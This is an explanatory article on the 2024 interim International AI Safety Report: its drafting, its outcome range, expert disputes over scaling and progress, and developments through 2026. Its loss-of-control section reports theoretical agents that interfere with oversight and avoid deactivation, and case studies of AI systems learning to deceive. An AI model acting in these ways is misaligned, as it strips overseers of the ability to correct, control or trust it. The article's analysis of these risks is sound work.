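# Possible Futures of General-Purpose AI in the 2024 Interim International AI Safety Report

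## The interim report and the range of outcomes it described

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. In May 2024 a group of 75 experts published an interim assessment of its risks, the UK government's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024). Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chaired the group. The full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025. In the interim report, the experts concluded that the capabilities of general-purpose AI could develop and affect society in many different ways, with "both very positive and very negative outcomes" possible even in the near future.

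### Origin and method

The project began at the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there agreed to support a review of the science, and the UK commissioned Bengio to lead it. The summit's chair set out the terms in the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023). Bengio's group was to summarise existing research on the most capable AI systems, not to produce new research or recommend policy or regulation.

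Sixteen writers drafted the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Twenty-six senior advisers commented on the text, as did a panel of 32 nominees, one each from 30 countries (including the US and China), the European Union and the United Nations. The procedure drew on that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, but gave governments less control. IPCC member states approve the summary for policymakers line by line, whereas the AI report's rules gave its chair the final say on scope, writers and wording.

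The same rules required the writers to state where experts agreed and where and why they disagreed, and to stay neutral on policy. Panel members who still objected to the near-final draft could have their objections printed. Only Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland did. He found the tone excessively negative and worried that readers would think the outlook was bleak no matter what anyone did.

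Bengio excluded AI companies from the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, although the writers cited company research and marked it with an asterisk in the references. This also excluded the people who knew most about models not yet released.

### Training, compute and scaling

An AI model, such as GPT-4, is the mathematical core of an AI product. An AI system is the product that developers build around a model, such as the ChatGPT app that ran on GPT-4. Developers train a model rather than programming its abilities line by line. In a typical exercise, the model receives the first 500 words of a Wikipedia article and predicts the 501st. Its first predictions are random, but an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make later ones more accurate. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model its general knowledge, mostly from internet text.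 Developers then refine the model's behaviour with a smaller amount of human feedback, in a stage called fine-tuning.

Compute is the computational resources used to train or run a model. Researchers often measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Google's PaLM model used 6,144 specialised chips for 50 days. Scaling means training new models with more compute and data than earlier ones. Many researchers credit scaling with most of the recent gains in capability, though they disagree about how far it can go.

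The definition of general-purpose AI includes even models that handle many tasks within a single field, such as structural biology. But general-purpose AI is a much weaker notion than artificial general intelligence, a possible future system that would equal or surpass people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The experts considered only systems at least as capable as the best of early 2024, and they left lethal autonomous weapons to other forums. Their "very negative outcomes" therefore do not cover every way AI could do great harm.

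### The two ends of the range

The experts described the positive outcomes in a few sentences. They wrote that if societies govern general-purpose AI properly, it could increase wellbeing and prosperity and lead to new scientific discoveries. They named education, medicine, research and productivity as the most promising areas. They did not estimate the size or likelihood of these gains because they had limited the report to risks.

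Some evidence of benefits appears in the chapter on risks, mostly under the heading of jobs. Studies had found that AI improved people's work in strategy consulting, customer support and programming. In a survey of 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in manufacturing and finance across seven OECD countries, about 80% of the workers who used AI said it had improved their performance. The writers did not connect these gains within existing jobs to a very positive outcome for society as a whole, so the good end of the range stays vague.

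The negative outcomes in the interim report included large-scale unemployment, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems. The report distinguished these from harms that were already happening and fairly well documented, such as scams, deepfake pornography and biased decisions. The evidence for the more serious possibilities was thinner in May 2024, and its gaps differed from one risk to another.

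Researchers had shown that AI systems could solve basic security exercises and hack a highly insecure website without help. The systems failed at attacks that needed many steps and longer planning, despite what the interim report called "consistent research efforts". The report found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated attacks and so give attackers an advantage over defenders. AI can also help defenders find and fix flaws faster, but installing the fixes still takes time, and attackers can exploit the flaws until then.

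For biological weapons, the interim report considered "uplift", meaning how much more a malicious person could do with an AI system than with the internet alone. Few studies had measured uplift, and their results were mixed. None had tested whether AI helps with the practical laboratory work an attacker would need to make and deliver a pathogen. The executive summary states that there was no strong evidence that current systems posed this risk. That finding rested on little evidence, and in the risk chapter the writers judged the public research insufficient to tell whether even near-term advances would provide uplift. The finding on hacking is firmer because researchers had repeatedly tried to get the dangerous behaviour and failed. The writers found so little scientific work on chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that they made no assessment of those risks.

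Job losses were the only severe harm that had already occurred on a small scale. After ChatGPT came into wide use, freelancers who offered writing, editing and proofreading lost work and income. By one estimate, AI could affect 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones, either by automating much of the work or by changing how people do it. Many economists expected new jobs to make up for some or all of the losses. Past job creation supported this expectation, since by 2018 more than six in ten workers held jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. But unemployment can rise while people retrain or move.

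A few economists had modelled a more extreme case, in which AI does virtually all knowledge work more cheaply than people and wages collapse across many sectors. The interim report called such scenarios "relatively fringe" among economists. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the scenario depends on how capable AI becomes, and the report described some support among AI researchers for the possibility that AI would match human experts at almost any cognitive task.

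Loss of control means that society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. Experts broadly agreed that AI systems in 2024 were too limited to pose this risk, but they disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

The main theoretical evidence came from mathematical models of idealised agents, meaning AI systems that plan and act in pursuit of a goal. In these models, many agents gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid deactivation because doing so helps achieve many different goals. However, most of the proofs assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas real developers have considerable influence over what their systems pursue. In a few case studies, AI systems also learned, without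 prompting, to create false beliefs in others because this served a goal. The interim report described the evidence for such behaviour under realistic conditions as weak and identified no agreed method for estimating the likelihood of a loss of control. It added that even an irreversible loss of control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread beyond anyone's power to recall them without causing the internet to collapse.

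### A range without probabilities

The experts defined risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. They gave no probability for any of the severe harms, explaining that methods for assessing AI risk were too immature for good quantitative analysis. They also did not write scenarios that trace dated steps to a good or bad future. The dated projections in the text concern inputs and resource use, such as compute and electricity. The central statement does not specify how many years "the near future" covers, and the concluding chapter also includes "anything in between" in the range of outcomes.

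The interim report's statement is so broad that almost any course of events would fit it. In practice, it is a reason not to plan with confidence in any one outcome. A government could not cite it as evidence that severe harm was either remote or on the way.

The experts gave three reasons why they and their colleagues judged the risks so differently, instead of assigning probabilities. People have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how rapidly AI capabilities will advance. Only the last is a forecast about AI itself. Suppose two researchers both expect that AI agents will soon find and exploit software flaws unaided. If one thinks hospitals and power companies will install fixes promptly and the other thinks they will be slow, they will rate the danger of hacking differently, and no new measurement of AI capabilities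 would settle their disagreement. In the conclusion, the experts added that the emergence of further risks could also depend on how successfully countries coordinate.

Press coverage emphasized the experts' uncertainty. Global News' *Will AI help or harm us?* (2024) answered its headline question with the word "unsure". Landi (2024), in *AI experts 'uncertain' on technology's future, report says*, quoted the two ends of the range as "very good" and "very bad", although the experts had written "very positive" and "very negative". Hemmadi (2024), in *Bengio's landmark report clocks pace of AI advances, potential risks* for the Canadian business site The Logic, described the report as the world's highest-stakes literature review, covering a field that was moving very fast in an unclear direction. Hemmadi added that the report was meant to inform policymakers, not to direct them.

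### Do societies' decisions determine the outcome?

The experts wrote with some confidence that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable and that the decisions of societies and governments will determine it. Those decisions cover who develops the technology, which problems it is meant to solve, who benefits, and how much anyone invests in research to reduce the risks. Bengio (2024) concluded in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, a post on his website, that people should act collectively as soon as possible, since nobody knows when AI might reach human level.

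An argument for this claim would have to compare decisions, for instance by showing that the good outcomes are more likely under one kind of regulation than under another. The interim report makes no such comparison. The writers set aside most of the benefits, all policy options, and political, legal and social measures against the risks, though they called these measures as important as the technical ones. They acknowledged that the pace of AI development depends partly on regulation but declined to discuss how. Seoighe asked that future editions cover the range of regulatory approaches. The official press release, the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024), went well beyond the text by presenting the research as showing what AI could do if governments and wider society failed to deepen their collaboration.

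Where the International AI Safety Report's interim edition does examine how companies and governments make decisions, much of what it describes limits their choices. A leading model costs a great deal to develop and little to distribute, so the company with the most capable one may quickly capture much of the market. This gives every developer a reason to hurry, and one that adopts strict safety standards alone may fall behind. Governments can end up in a similar race if they loosen their rules to attract AI companies. New rules may be out of date by the time they take effect. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, nobody has a practical way to withdraw it. These pressures don't make a bad outcome inevitable, but a society could end up with a future it did not want because its rivals would not slow down.

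In 2025 the company Mechanize, which aims to automate the entire economy, took the opposite position in an essay called "The future of AI is already written". Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the essay, had been one of the sixteen writers of the interim report. Drago (2025) replied in *Technocalvinism* that total technological determinism is wrong and that people can still influence which technologies arrive first. Part of this dispute may be about timescale. A government can forbid a use of AI within its borders this year, and a company can choose which product to build next. Over several decades, economic and military competition may reward whoever adopts the technology fastest, regardless of what they would have preferred. The experts' claim is most plausible for the shorter period.

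The lack of a policy ranking in the interim report is defensible. The governments at Bletchley Park had ruled out policy recommendations before the work began, and the writers had only about six months. If they had ranked policies by their likely effects, some of the nominating governments would probably have read the ranking as advice. The chair, Bengio, did have policy views of his own. Three days after the report was published, 25 scientists set out urgent policy priorities for governments in the journal *Science*, as the University of Oxford (2024) announced, and Dazed listed Bengio among them.

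This reply explains the missing recommendations better than it explains the missing analysis. A report can describe what a policy has done or might do without recommending it, as the IPCC regularly does with climate policies. The experts were not strictly neutral either. In their conclusion they appealed to the precautionary principle, the idea that a serious possible harm can justify action before there is proof. They inferred from it an urgent need to build consensus and to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks.

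Even with a full analysis of policy, "determine" would have been too strong a word, because governments can fund or restrict the training of models with more compute and data, but they can't decide whether it works. The experts did not know whether this approach would keep producing more capable models or whether further progress would need new discoveries.

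## Why its experts disagreed about the pace of progress

Some experts thought a slowdown in progress was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. The UK government's interim report never defines "slow", "rapid" or "extremely rapid", or gives the number of experts who held each view. The two positions also overlap as worded, since someone who gave a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance could have agreed with both.

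The experts broadly agreed that test scores had risen as companies trained models with more compute and data. They disagreed about whether scaling, together with refinements of existing techniques, would keep progress rapid and fix problems such as unreliability and factual errors. If not, substantial further progress would require new conceptual breakthroughs. Whether companies could keep finding enough chips, data and electricity was a separate question.

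### The case for scaling

The optimists' best evidence was a set of scaling laws, which are regular relations that researchers have observed between a model's size, data or compute and its performance. The writers cited Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues' *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Each team trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, a number that falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Hoffmann and colleagues found that a short formula fitted their results:

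L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains however large the model and its data become, because no model can predict text perfectly. The researchers estimated A, B, α and β from their experiments. Both exponents were roughly 0.3, so doubling the number of parameters shrinks A/N^α by about a fifth. Each further gain takes more computation than the last, but developers can estimate its size before training the model. Research of this kind guided the development of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

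A lower loss matters because a model must learn some of the skills used to write text in order to predict it well. Predicting the last line of a worked sum, for example, is easier for a model that can add. Scores on broad benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, also rose with scale. In 2019 the most advanced language model, GPT-2, could not always count to ten. By 2024 Claude 3 was approaching the performance of graduate-level experts on a set of questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Researchers wrote those questions after Claude 3's initial training, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

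Progress was especially quick on MATH, a benchmark of mathematical problems. GPT-4 scored 42.5% in early tests. Zhou and colleagues then reached 84.3%, close to the score of expert human testers, by having a version of GPT-4 write and run code to check its own answers. In the January 2025 report, the UK government gave a score of 94.8% for OpenAI's o1 model. Since Zhou and colleagues did not train a larger model, the jump from 42.5% to 84.3% is weak evidence for the benefits of scale, but it is better evidence that refining existing techniques can raise performance substantially.

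The optimists inferred from this record that models had made real advances in understanding and reasoning. They thought that much more compute, with "perhaps moderate conceptual innovations", could produce systems that perform at or above a broadly human level on most cognitive tasks. The writers cited one work for this view, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), whose authors included Bengio, Sören Mindermann (the interim report's scientific lead), and four of the report's senior advisers. The paper is about risks and policy, so it is better evidence that leading researchers held the view than that the view was right.

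Scaling laws are also a limited basis for forecasts. They summarise past experiments and may not hold for models much larger than those the researchers trained. They predict a model's loss, but a developer cannot tell from the loss whether the model will be able to do a particular job.

### The case for new breakthroughs

The sceptics accepted the scores but doubted that they measured understanding. They argued that deep learning, the approach behind all the leading models, lacks components of intelligence that more data and compute will not supply. One is causal reasoning, for which the report cited Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's *The Book of Why*. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, and a system that learns only which things occur together may miss the difference. The sceptics also argued that deep learning lacks common sense and flexible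 world models, which are internal pictures of how things work that let a system predict what will happen in unfamiliar situations. The report's sources for this were Yann LeCun's *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning* (2018) and Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is harder than we think* (2021) and *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (2023).

Most of these works predate GPT-4, so they could not show that it had the same faults. Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave abstract reasoning puzzles to both people and GPT-4, and GPT-4 did much worse.

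Berglund and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that a model may learn from its training data that "Olaf Scholz was the ninth Chancellor of Germany" and still fail when asked who the ninth Chancellor was. A person who knew the one fact would know the other. The result suggests that the model had learned which words follow which, rather than a fact it could use in either direction. However, models could reverse such a sentence when it appeared in the prompt, so the failure is narrower than it first seems.

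The sceptics also had reason to distrust the benchmarks. Developers had sometimes accidentally trained models on the test answers, which raises scores without making the models more capable. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) rewrote part of the MATH benchmark so that the details of each problem could change, and models then solved far fewer of the problems. Comparisons with people can be just as unreliable. The "human performance" figure for ImageNet, a test of image recognition, comes from one graduate student's labels.

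If the sceptics were right, the wait for a major breakthrough could be long. Such breakthroughs are rare, and nobody can plan when they will happen. The Transformer, the network design behind most leading models, dates from 2017, and by May 2024 no alternative had consistently outperformed it. Even after a breakthrough, developers would need time to adapt equipment and working habits built around the older methods.

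### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Governments want to know when a model will be able to do something specific, such as hack a power company, but scaling laws are little help in predicting that. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. Rishi Bommasani, later one of the interim report's writers, was a co-author. For example, models above a certain size could add large numbers accurately when prompted to work step by step, although nobody had programmed them to do so. If abilities emerge like this, dangerous ones could appear without warning.

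Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness can come from how researchers score the test. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, and the model's errors on each digit are independent. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will get the whole answer right only about 11% of the time. At 90% per digit the figure is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. Steady improvement on individual digits will therefore look like a leap to a researcher who counts only fully correct answers.

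This explains how an ability can seem to appear suddenly, but it only partly solves the forecasting problem. Users need the whole answer to be right, and a forecaster has to know in advance which smoother measure to track. The interim report treated how far ahead anyone could predict new abilities as an open question. Scale could even make models worse at some tasks. When researchers asked for a well-known phrase with a new ending, larger models were more likely to repeat the familiar ending. Later work found that some declines of this kind reverse in still larger models.

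### Could both sides have been right?

The interim report suggested that the two views were "not necessarily incompatible". Models in 2024 reasoned worse than most people, as the sceptics held, but each generation improved on the last. Researchers were also trying to make models reason more slowly and deliberately and act on their own.

The views could also fit together because neither side drew a clear line between a refinement and a breakthrough. The optimists allowed for moderate new ideas, while the sceptics thought significant ones were needed. Inference scaling, in which a model uses more compute on each problem, could count as either. Experts on both sides could therefore claim to have expected the same later progress.

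### Three limitations, two and a half years later

In May 2024 most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could not develop entirely novel complex ideas, reliably avoid false statements or control a robot to do useful household tasks. Sceptics would expect scaling alone not to remove the deeper limitations, so whether these persist is a rough test of their view.

AI can now develop new, complex ideas, at least in mathematics. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many other results. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a list of logical conditions with three terms each. According to the hypothesis, the time any method needs in the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of variables. An internal Claude model found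 the core of a faster method with no human input, and Anthropic announced the method in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians announced the next day that it had passed their checks. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that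 Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The 3-SAT result is therefore the clearer test of what AI can do alone.

Nobody yet has a readable version of the Riemann proof. Romero (2026) reported in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran past 250,000 pages. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why. Nearly every human proof builds on known mathematics, as both of these results do, so a sceptic who might deny that they are "entirely" novel on those grounds would have to say the same of most human research.

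These results are hard to reconcile with the slowdown that some experts had thought was by far the most likely outcome. But they do not show that scaling alone was enough, because companies had changed both their training methods and the amount of compute they used.

Models still do not reliably avoid false statements. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second among all models in accuracy on a factual knowledge test. Yet it gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of declining to answer. In late October the same firm had measured rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If a model could answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give about 24 false answers to the other 40 at GPT-6.2 Astra's rate, and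 fewer than two at Gemini 4 Argon's.

The difference in how often companies' models guess complicates both positions. GPT-6.2 Astra has more knowledge than almost any other model but still guesses more than half the time when it lacks the answer, so greater knowledge has not made it reliable. But Gemini 4 Argon's low guessing rate makes it doubtful that frequent guessing is a fixed flaw of current methods. Developers' training choices may affect guessing more than scale or a breakthrough would.

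Household robots best match what the experts described in 2024. According to the interim report, robots were weak then because developers found it hard to collect data on robots' movements and to connect general-purpose models to the systems that control motors. Planning is no longer the obvious obstacle, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 on a trial version of a test that Artificial Analysis uses to measure how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world.

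In August 2026, companies had only just started taking pre-orders for home robots that do laundry and tidy rooms (Ghoshal, 2026, *Household robot promises to handle chores for under $1,700*). Nori, which makes the robot in that headline, planned a second batch of just 100. A San Francisco company is betting that humanoid robots can cope with cluttered homes well enough to provide a cleaning service (Frandino, 2026, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*). Prices and pre-orders are evidence of commercial confidence, but they don't show that the machines work dependably. Analysts cited by Liao (2026), in *General-purpose home robots face sensing test*, considered reliability in a complex, constantly changing home the key to commercial success.

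### What contributors argue now

Several contributors have since restated their views, and the dispute has partly moved from whether AI will keep improving to how quickly the improvements will change society. Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the interim report, now expect capabilities to continue improving quickly. They set out their position with Sayash Kapoor, who joined the writers for the January 2025 report, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three argued that people and organisations will adapt more slowly than the technology advances, and that this will set the pace of social change. Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years unless someone finds a safe way to shorten them.

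This position continues one that Narayanan and Kapoor set out in April 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argued that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which were transformative but still "normal". On this view, extremely rapid progress in capabilities need not bring equally rapid change in daily life.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. This gap matches progress on the three limitations fairly well. AI has advanced furthest in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof line by line, and much less at household tasks, where no such check exists. The gap matches progress on factual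 accuracy less well, since many facts are easy to look up.

Bengio has put more weight on the possibility of faster change. In a note to the January 2025 report, published by the UK government, he wrote that new test results were evidence that the pace of advances "may remain high or even accelerate". He and many other experts had until recently thought one of those results, a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, was out of reach. He also called for a better understanding of how developers' use of AI might affect the speed of AI development.

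The two positions differ most over whether AI can take over AI research, which could let each improvement help produce the next. The rejected papers are evidence that AI agents could not yet do the open-ended part of that research in 2026. But computers can measure the results of much AI research, such as whether a new training method reaches the same loss with less compute. AI could speed up that part well before it can write a paper that reviewers accept.

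## What drives progress and what could slow it

According to the UK government's interim report, developers had improved general-purpose AI by simultaneously increasing training compute, training data, and algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a training method needs to reach a given level of performance. Training compute was growing about 4x a year, training data 2.5x, and algorithmic efficiency 1.5x to 3x. Scaling can keep progress rapid only if companies can continue these increases.

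### Where the growth came from

In 2010 a notable AI model took about 10^15 FLOP to train. Inflection-2, the largest model of 2023 with a public compute figure, took 10^25, or ten billion times as much. Over 15 years, the compute a dollar could buy rose only 50- to 200-fold, so the Interim International AI Safety Report concluded that the growth came more from higher spending than from better hardware.

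Companies have increased training compute by buying more chips and running them for longer. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth since 2018. Runs can't lengthen forever, because a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Compute growth could therefore slow after 2027 unless developers add chips faster.

Datasets grew from about two billion tokens for the original Transformer in 2017 to more than three trillion in 2023. Efficiency gains are harder to see because they come from many small changes to network designs and training methods. Researchers measure them by how much compute it now takes to match an old result. For language models, that amount had halved about every eight months since 2012, a gain of 2.8x a year.

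### The projection for the end of 2026

The 2024 Interim International AI Safety Report projected that, if these trends continued, by the end of 2026 developers would train some models with 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest 2023 models, using methods 3 to 20 times more efficient. Multiplying the two ranges together implies that a developer using 2023 methods would need 120 to 2,000 times the compute of the largest 2023 models to match the resulting models.

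Compounding the yearly rates roughly reproduces these ranges. At 4x a year, compute would grow 64x in three years. Over two years and eight months, about the time from the writing of the interim report to the end of 2026, compute would grow 40x and efficiency 3x to 19x.

Multiplying growth in compute by gains in efficiency treats the two as independent, which they may not be. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In an example with invented numbers, one network design makes a small run 1.1x as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4x as efficient. If real methods behave like this, a company that stopped adding compute would also miss out on some gains in efficiency.

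The UK government's January 2025 report projected that compute would grow about 100x by the end of 2026 and 10,000x by 2030. It put the gain from algorithms at about 27x, based on three years of tripling. Multiplied by the 100x growth in compute, this gives a combined gain of about 2,700x.

The interim report's compute projection was about right or somewhat too high, depending on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 50x the compute used for Inflection-2 and within the projected range. But OpenAI never published the compute for GPT-4. If GPT-4 used twice as much as Inflection-2, Grok 4 used only 25x as much as GPT-4, which is below the projected range. Developers may also have trained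 larger models without disclosing them.

Most of Anthropic's training runs were much smaller. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is under 10 times the Inflection-2 figure. These included some of the models that advanced the state of the art. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total covers later stages of training as well as pre-training.

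The projection concerned only "some" models, so these figures can't refute it. Anthropic's statement about "most" of its models also leaves room for exceptions, and a commenter in the same LessWrong thread guessed that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. The figures are also a poor guide to other companies. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though it can't see their training data.

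Both reports probably underestimated the gains from algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), co-written by Anson Ho, who also helped write the January 2025 report, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would rise 216x in three years, compared with 20x and 27x at the top of the two reports' projections. Even with only a 25x rise in compute, effective compute would grow 5,400x. The comparison is rough because researchers measure efficiency in different ways, but it fits Kaplan's view that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than larger training runs.

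This is a problem for laws that identify powerful models by training compute. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below it. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Data, electricity, chips and money

The interim report identified four shortages that could slow scaling. Some researchers expected a lack of good, accessible online text to slow it by 2030, and lawsuits over the use of data could make the shortage worse. Developers had several ways to stretch the supply. Training on the same text four times helps about as much as having four times the data, although further repeats help less. In one study, adding computer code improved a model's handling of ordinary language as much as doubling the text would have. If those gains multiply,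 they are equivalent to 8x the data, enough for a little over two years if the data used in training grows 2.5x a year. Developers can also generate text with AI, but training on it may improve a model less than training on human writing and may gradually amplify biases.

Anthropic's results show no sign of a data shortage so far. Its pre-training loss stayed at 0.279 for three successive Claude models between June 2024 and February 2025. It then fell to 0.250 in April 2026 and to 0.225 in an unreleased model that November, according to 机器之心. Better methods may have made up for scarcer data, but if so, the shortage did not stop progress.

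The interim report cited a projection that AI would need at least 70 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2026, roughly what Austria or Finland consumes. The power supply at a single site limits training more tightly, because the chips for a run usually have to be close together and new power lines take years to plan and build. In 2024 one company had just bought a data centre with a 960-megawatt supply, enough for a run about 100 times the size of GPT-4's. Epoch AI has since estimated the capacity of Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle at about 1,100 megawatts. By November 2026 it ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest site. The interim report's arithmetic implies that New Carlisle could power a larger run than any yet known, so electricity at a single site was probably not the main limit on the runs of 2026.

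Chip shortages take longer to fix because a new factory is very expensive and takes three to five years to build. Shortages of memory and other components had already delayed deliveries in 2024. According to the interim report, AI companies could keep scaling for a while by buying a larger share of the chips that factories produced.

That strategy has a limit, because training compute can't outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely. The world's AI compute capacity grew 2.6x in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If the largest training runs grow 4x a year, each year's largest run takes up about 1.5 times as much of the world's capacity as the last. There was still room for this at the end of 2025, when Epoch AI estimated that the five leading developers together probably used less than half of all AI compute.

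Money was the least pressing of the four constraints in 2024. Large technology companies had enough cash to fund training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger than their latest, though anything beyond that would be harder to finance. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4.

Total spending on compute has risen much faster. Josh You estimated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic nearly $10 billion from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies also need compute to serve customers and run experiments, so a company's compute budget can grow much faster than the cost of its largest training run.

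The January 2025 report was more definite about these limits and described scaling at the current pace as likely to be feasible until about 2030. It drew on Jaime Sevilla and colleagues' *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), which estimated that a company could train a model with about 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of the decade. That is 400 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4. Companies might still decide that such a model would not repay its cost.

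### Cheap improvements after training

Developers can also improve a model after pre-training by fine-tuning it, giving it tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, or having it produce several answers and pick the best. The interim report found that many of these methods raised a benchmark score more than using 5x the training compute would have, and some raised it more than using 20x would have.

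These methods cost far less than training a new model, so people without large budgets can use them. Because people can apply them after a model is released, its abilities at release are a poor guide to what it will eventually do. A government that tested a model at release could miss an ability that a user unlocks six months later with a better prompt or a new tool.

Kaplan's article gives later evidence that these improvements matter. Reinforcement learning is a stage after pre-training in which a model attempts tasks and training rewards successful attempts. The three Claude models with the same pre-training loss scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

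OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 also had almost identical losses, but o1 scored 142.5 and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than either but scored 137. Part of o1's advantage came from using more compute on each problem, so training does not explain the whole gap.

The industry's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, a month before the interim report came out. Epoch AI notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that these changes sped up progress.

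Improving a model after training once took little compute, but one method, reinforcement learning, now takes a large amount. This is one reason Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. The interim report also warned that companies might find fewer post-training improvements if they slowed the scaling of training.

### AI that helps with AI research

In 2024 researchers were already using language models to write code, select training data and produce examples for fine-tuning. The interim report did not estimate how much this sped up their work. It noted only that the effect would become harder to predict as AI became more capable.

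By January 2025 the experts had a direct comparison of AI agents and human engineers. *RE-Bench* (Wijk et al., 2024) gave both the same seven research engineering tasks, such as making code run faster on a GPU. The best agents scored about four times as high as the engineers when each had two hours per task, but the engineers were slightly ahead when each had eight. The agents could try many ideas quickly, but people made better use of extra time. Since real research projects last weeks or months, the eight-hour result was the better guide to how far AI was from replacing researchers.

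The most detailed later evidence comes from inside one company, Anthropic. Staff of METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks there interviewing employees and reviewing internal data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

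METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of it, but stressed that this was very uncertain. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help.

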